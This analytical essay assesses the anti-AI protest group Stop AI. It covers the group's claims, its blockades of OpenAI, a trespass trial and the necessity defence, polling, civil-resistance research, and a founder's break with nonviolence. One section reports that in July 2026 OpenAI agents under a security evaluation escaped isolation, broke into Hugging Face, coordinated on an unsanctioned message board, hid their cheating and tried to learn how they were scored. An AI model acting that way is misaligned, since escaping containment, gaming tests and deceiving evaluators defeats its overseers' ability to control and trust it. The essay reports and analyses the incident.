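In its April 2025 release, the group also argued that AGI, as OpenAI itself defines it, could take most or all jobs. It said that Altman therefore wants to give everyone part of the proceeds as a basic income, but that he "will keep the money for himself" and people will starve.

The job losses plausibly follow from the definition, but not necessarily. A machine may be able to do a job and still not be used for it, because it costs too much, the law forbids it or customers prefer a person. For much the same reason, AI Impacts told its respondents to consider only whether automation would be feasible.

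The claim about Altman's intentions has almost no support. The group cited his joke about the end of the world, which has nothing to do with whether he would share money. It also mentioned his basic-income trial "in the Bay Area", although the three-year experiment it cited paid people in Texas and Illinois. A stronger version of the worry would not depend on his character. People who live on payments from a company that no longer needs their work have little power to demand the payments, whoever runs the company. Governments could tax the company and pay the income themselves, which would be far less drastic than a ban but would require them to remain more powerful than the company. The July release dropped the whole passage.

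### AGI in 2025

The group believed the danger was close. It said in its releases that Altman had "alluded to" achieving AGI in 2025, and on its event page it turned this into a statement that AGI "will arrive in 2025". The source is a November 2024 interview in which the host asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025 and he answered, "AGI". He could have been making a forecast or just expressing a hope.

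The releases also called OpenAI's o3 model "potentially AGI" because of its score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for computers. They cited the announcement of the result by ARC Prize, which runs the test. But in that announcement François Chollet, who designed the test, wrote that passing it "does not equate to achieving AGI". He called the result a breakthrough, but didn't think o3 was AGI because it still failed at some very easy tasks.

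The group's forecast of the timing was nonetheless better than its evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI released Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios. If it does, the group was only about a year early. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey had given even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, though this is a more demanding standard than OpenAI's. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". This is a problem for a ban on AGI as such. A law would need a measurable threshold, because otherwise a company could always claim that its latest model fell just short.

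### The companies' conduct in 2026

The best support for the charge of recklessness came after Kirchner disappeared. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Axios reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating instructions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

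California sued OpenAI in November 2026, claiming that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet ruled on the claim. A win for California would show that OpenAI failed to contain its agents during a test, which is far from showing that AGI would kill everyone. But the incident undermines any assurance that a developer can safely study a dangerous system simply by confining it.

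There is also evidence of restraint. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and Altman agreed, according to The Conversation's *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if safety preparations weren't ready. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety projects.

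The same day, OpenAI disclosed that in September it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model to do safety work. It proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as safety methods improve, and said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its own future. OpenAI's position on the burden of proof is close to Stop AI's, except that OpenAI asks for adequate evidence before each advance rather than absolute proof.

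These steps count against the view that the companies don't care whether people live, but they do less to show that voluntary restraint is enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that stops alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up, which is why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace.

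## The moral case for civil disobedience and the evidence that it works

In a statement for a press conference on 21 November 2025, Kirchner said he and his co-defendants had a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from developing superintelligence. He called this "equivalent to allowing the murder" of people he loved and of everyone else on earth. A year earlier, on the podcast *For Humanity*, he had said he wanted to find "an aggressive prosecutor" to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people". Techdirt quotes both remarks.

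### The comparison with murder

Attempted murder requires an intention to kill, and there is no sign that OpenAI's executives have one. Altman's "lights out for all of us" described a worst case, not a goal. Reichstadter tweeted that the people at OpenAI "want to see you dead", a much stronger accusation than the case needs.

Recklessness fits better. A reckless person knows that an act carries a serious and unjustified risk and does it anyway. If a driver races down a crowded street and kills someone, a California court can sometimes convict him of murder, because the law treats conscious disregard for life as a form of malice, but it can't convict him of attempted murder if he misses everyone. Kirchner's prosecutor would face the same difficulty, since a murder charge requires a death and extinction would leave nobody to bring the charge. That is a good reason to outlaw creating the risk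 itself, as the law does with drunk driving. But the charge of recklessness depends on whether the risk is unjustified, which the companies dispute.

A third wrong is imposing a risk on people without their consent, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If a man points a revolver with one of its twenty chambers loaded at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger, he has done something terrible even if the gun doesn't fire, and his reasons hardly matter. The risk he imposed was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI.

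Drivers and airlines also endanger people who never agreed to it, so consent can't be necessary for every risk. Societies accept these risks because they are small, most people share the benefits, and elected governments set the rules. A 5% risk of extinction is far from small, and in February 2025 no American law required a company to get anyone's approval before taking it. This seems to be the strongest form of Kirchner's accusation, but it doesn't support a permanent ban, because people can consent. If a well-informed public voted to accept a very low risk, the objection would be much weaker, even though the losing minority and later generations would not have agreed.

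Kirchner claims a "legal obligation", but American law rarely requires people to stop other people's crimes. At most, it excuses those who break a lesser law to do so. A moral obligation is more plausible. But a duty to prevent harm is a duty to do something that might prevent it, so a moral obligation to blockade depends on whether blockades help.

Kirchner also said that he and his colleagues didn't care about their criminal records, because a record "doesn't matter" to people who will soon be dead. That is true only if they do die soon. If the chance of extinction is 99%, a record hardly matters, but if it is 5%, they will probably live with the record for decades. Someone could reasonably accept that. The remark shows how little Kirchner thought he had to lose, but it isn't evidence of what the blockades could achieve.

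### The blockades and the trial

According to Techdirt, the group blocked the road in front of OpenAI on 12 September 2024 and the company's entrance on 24 September and 21 October. For the October blockade, the group planned to return after each arrest until a court kept the protesters in custody, and then to plead necessity at trial.

On 22 February 2025, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices on Third Street and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters refused, and officers cut the chain. This account comes from the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

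Techdirt gives a trial date of 6 January 2025 for Kirchner and Reichstadter, over the 2024 blockades, and 20 October 2025 for a jury trial of those two with Derek Allen and Wynd Kaufmyn. Neither trial seems to have gone ahead as planned, because in 2026 Gazetteer SF described Kaufmyn as the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. In November 2025 the group's public defender served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a theatre, but the court quashed it in December. Kirchner missed a hearing on 21 November, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

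The jury found Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, guilty of all four charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The San Francisco District Attorney announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. Her lawyer said the judge then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment problems, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that she went to jail on 14 August and is believed to be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence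 Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity* includes a recording of her speaking from jail.

### The necessity defence

The necessity defence excuses a crime that someone commits in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Under California's standard jury instruction, defendants have to prove that each of six things is more likely true than not:

1. They acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else.
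2. They had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Their acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
4. They actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. They did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The group could make a good case on the third, fourth and sixth points. A chained door is a hazard in a fire, but a small one compared with extinction. The protesters' willingness to go to jail is decent evidence that they believed what they said. They also did nothing to bring AGI closer.

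The first point is much harder. Kaufmyn said in November 2025 that there was "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years", as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported. Courts usually look for a more immediate danger, like a child locked in a hot car. The group's best answer would be that the last chance to prevent a harm can come long before the harm itself. If someone is pouring a slow poison into a reservoir, stopping them is urgent even if nobody will fall ill for a year. But then the group would have to show that 22 February 2025 was close to the last chance, and it had no way to do that. Remmelt Ellen also wanted to rely on harms that AI was already causing. Those harms are immediate, but blocking a door for a few hours does very little about faked videos or lost jobs.

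The second point may be harder still. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a tax office in Arizona over American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeal court ruled that people who break one law to protest about something else can never plead necessity, because they could always try to persuade Congress instead. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but its reasoning applies easily to people who trespass to stop AGI. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention to City Hall, since legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

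Lawsuits are another alternative. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a court to freeze frontier AI development (Nagle, 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, so nobody could have brought quite the same case in February 2025.

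On the fifth point, a reasonable person could well believe that AGI is dangerous, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. But it is harder to justify the belief that a chain on one door was necessary to prevent extinction.

It isn't clear whether the judge let the jury consider necessity. Russell's testimony suggests that the jurors heard some evidence about the danger, and ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reported that they were not convinced the danger justified breaking the law. Either way, the defence failed. The group had written that winning might let it block AI offices "to our heart's content", but an acquittal would have achieved less than that, because one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next.

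### Whether the public wants a ban

Stop AI also claimed to be acting for the majority. The Proposal cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, in which 82% of Americans said they did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted AI development to slow down, and 63% agreed that regulators "should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence". The Proposal concludes that the majority "already wants AI development to stop".

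Only the 63% comes close to supporting that. People who want development to slow down have not asked for it to stop, and people who distrust self-regulation may want a regulator, which Stop AI thought could never be enough. Even the 63% concerns superintelligence, whereas the group wanted to destroy every model at the level of GPT-4. The question set no time limit, and someone who wants regulators to prevent superintelligence today might change their mind if researchers learned to control it. The 67% who favoured limits even at the risk of falling behind China supported restricting powerful models, not abolishing them.

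In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll that came closer to measuring support for a permanent ban. It found that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines support for PauseAI's position with support for Kirchner's, so it can't show that a majority backs his. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The public seems to want much more caution than American law required when the group was blocking doors, but these polls are better evidence of support for a conditional ban or strict regulation than for a permanent ban.

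People can also agree with a pollster without doing anything about it. Ellen made this point in 2024, saying he expected most Americans not to feel strongly yet. About 20 people came to the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

### The 3.5% rule

The group's plan was to grow until 3.5% of the population was protesting peacefully. "If we get that 3.5% population threshold we can stop AI development," it wrote. With about 340 million people in the United States, that means

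0.035 × 340 million ≈ 12 million people,

or some 600,000 times the crowd at the press conference.

The number comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it fully achieved its goal soon after its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By that standard, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that none of the campaigns had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at the peak.

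Stop AI reported the study's comparison between peaceful and violent campaigns fairly, but it wanted a new law, and the study didn't cover campaigns for new laws. The Proposal tries to make the study apply by calling the American government "tyrannical" for refusing to protect people from AI, but that label doesn't make Stop AI's campaign similar to the ones in the study. Mass protest often brings down rulers because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying them. The nearest equivalent here might be a refusal to work by AI companies' engineers, who number far fewer than 12 million. A permanent ban would also have to survive every later election, while a revolution has to succeed only once.

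In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth later cautioned that the 3.5% rule is a pattern in past campaigns and not a recipe for future ones, and identified two exceptions, in Brunei and Bahrain, where movements that passed the threshold failed. Most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached 3.5%. A movement that can bring that many people into the streets has usually already won over much of the country, so the crowd may be partly a sign of approaching success as well as a cause of it.

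The Proposal also offers a much easier plan, saying that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The group's own experience counts against this. Police removed the February 2025 blockade by cutting a chain, and OpenAI went on to release far more powerful models. Ellen, more modestly, thought that a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, but that restrictions would have to come from many communities working together.

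### Just Stop Oil

The Proposal cited Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for blocking roads, as proof that small blockades can work. It said the group, with far less than 1% of the population, had "just won" its first demand by pressuring Parliament into issuing no new oil and gas licences.

Just Stop Oil's demand was largely met, but it is doubtful that its protests were the reason. The Conservative government kept granting licences throughout the group's most disruptive protests. The policy changed because Labour, which had promised to issue no licences for new fields, won the general election of July 2024. Just Stop Oil may have helped make that promise attractive, but many other organisations wanted it too, and Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had publicly condemned the group's tactics.

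When Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it was stopping, its official reason was that its demand had succeeded. Index on Censorship reported that the imprisonment of activists was clearly also a major concern. A spokesperson said "all our most radical people are in prison".

There is better evidence for an indirect effect. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the British public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. In a 2024 paper in *Nature Sustainability*, they reported that people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. If the same is true of AI protests, Stop AI's blockades might raise support for PauseAI more than for a permanent ban.

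The British case is a precedent for winning less than the group wanted, even by the group's own account. Labour let existing oil fields continue, and a later government can start issuing licences again.

### Nonviolence and the events of November 2025

The Proposal says "We will never turn violent" and promises to condemn anyone who does. In November 2025 the group said that Kirchner, one of its founders, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The member feared that he might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. According to the group, Kirchner accepted responsibility later that day and agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done. The group expelled him, told the police and warned the companies. When he disappeared, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Techdirt, citing the *San Francisco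 Standard*, reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". The group said it knew of no specific threat.

These events led to an argument about whether the group's language was dangerous. In Kaitlyn Tiffany's December 2025 *Atlantic* article about the disappearance, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that talk of certain extinction can make any measure seem justified. Ellen replied that many people who expect extinction soon would never consider violence.

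Torres is right about the logic. An act that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, so someone who reasons only in this way could excuse almost anything. The calculation is worthless in practice, because nobody can measure such a tiny effect or even tell whether the act would reduce the risk. An attack on AI researchers could easily discredit everyone who wants AI regulated. The comparison with murder makes the problem worse, because most people think force is permissible against a murderer. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people treated AGI developers with precaution proportional to the danger, many "would have a bullet put through their head", which is hard to reconcile with the group's pledge.

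Ellen is probably right that most believers aren't violent. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures. Pho's example is Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, who was endangering only himself. But Torres's argument doesn't require most believers to be violent, since a few could do great harm.

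Replacing "certain" with "5%" would not help much either, because 5% of eight billion lives is still 400 million. Anyone who warns honestly of a catastrophe on this scale, including nuclear war, has to use numbers that could seem to excuse terrible acts. The safeguard is to refuse violence whatever the numbers are. Stop AI's pledge was partly a refusal of this kind, but the group also defended it by saying that "violence will not work". That reason is weaker because it no longer holds for anyone who becomes convinced that violence would work.
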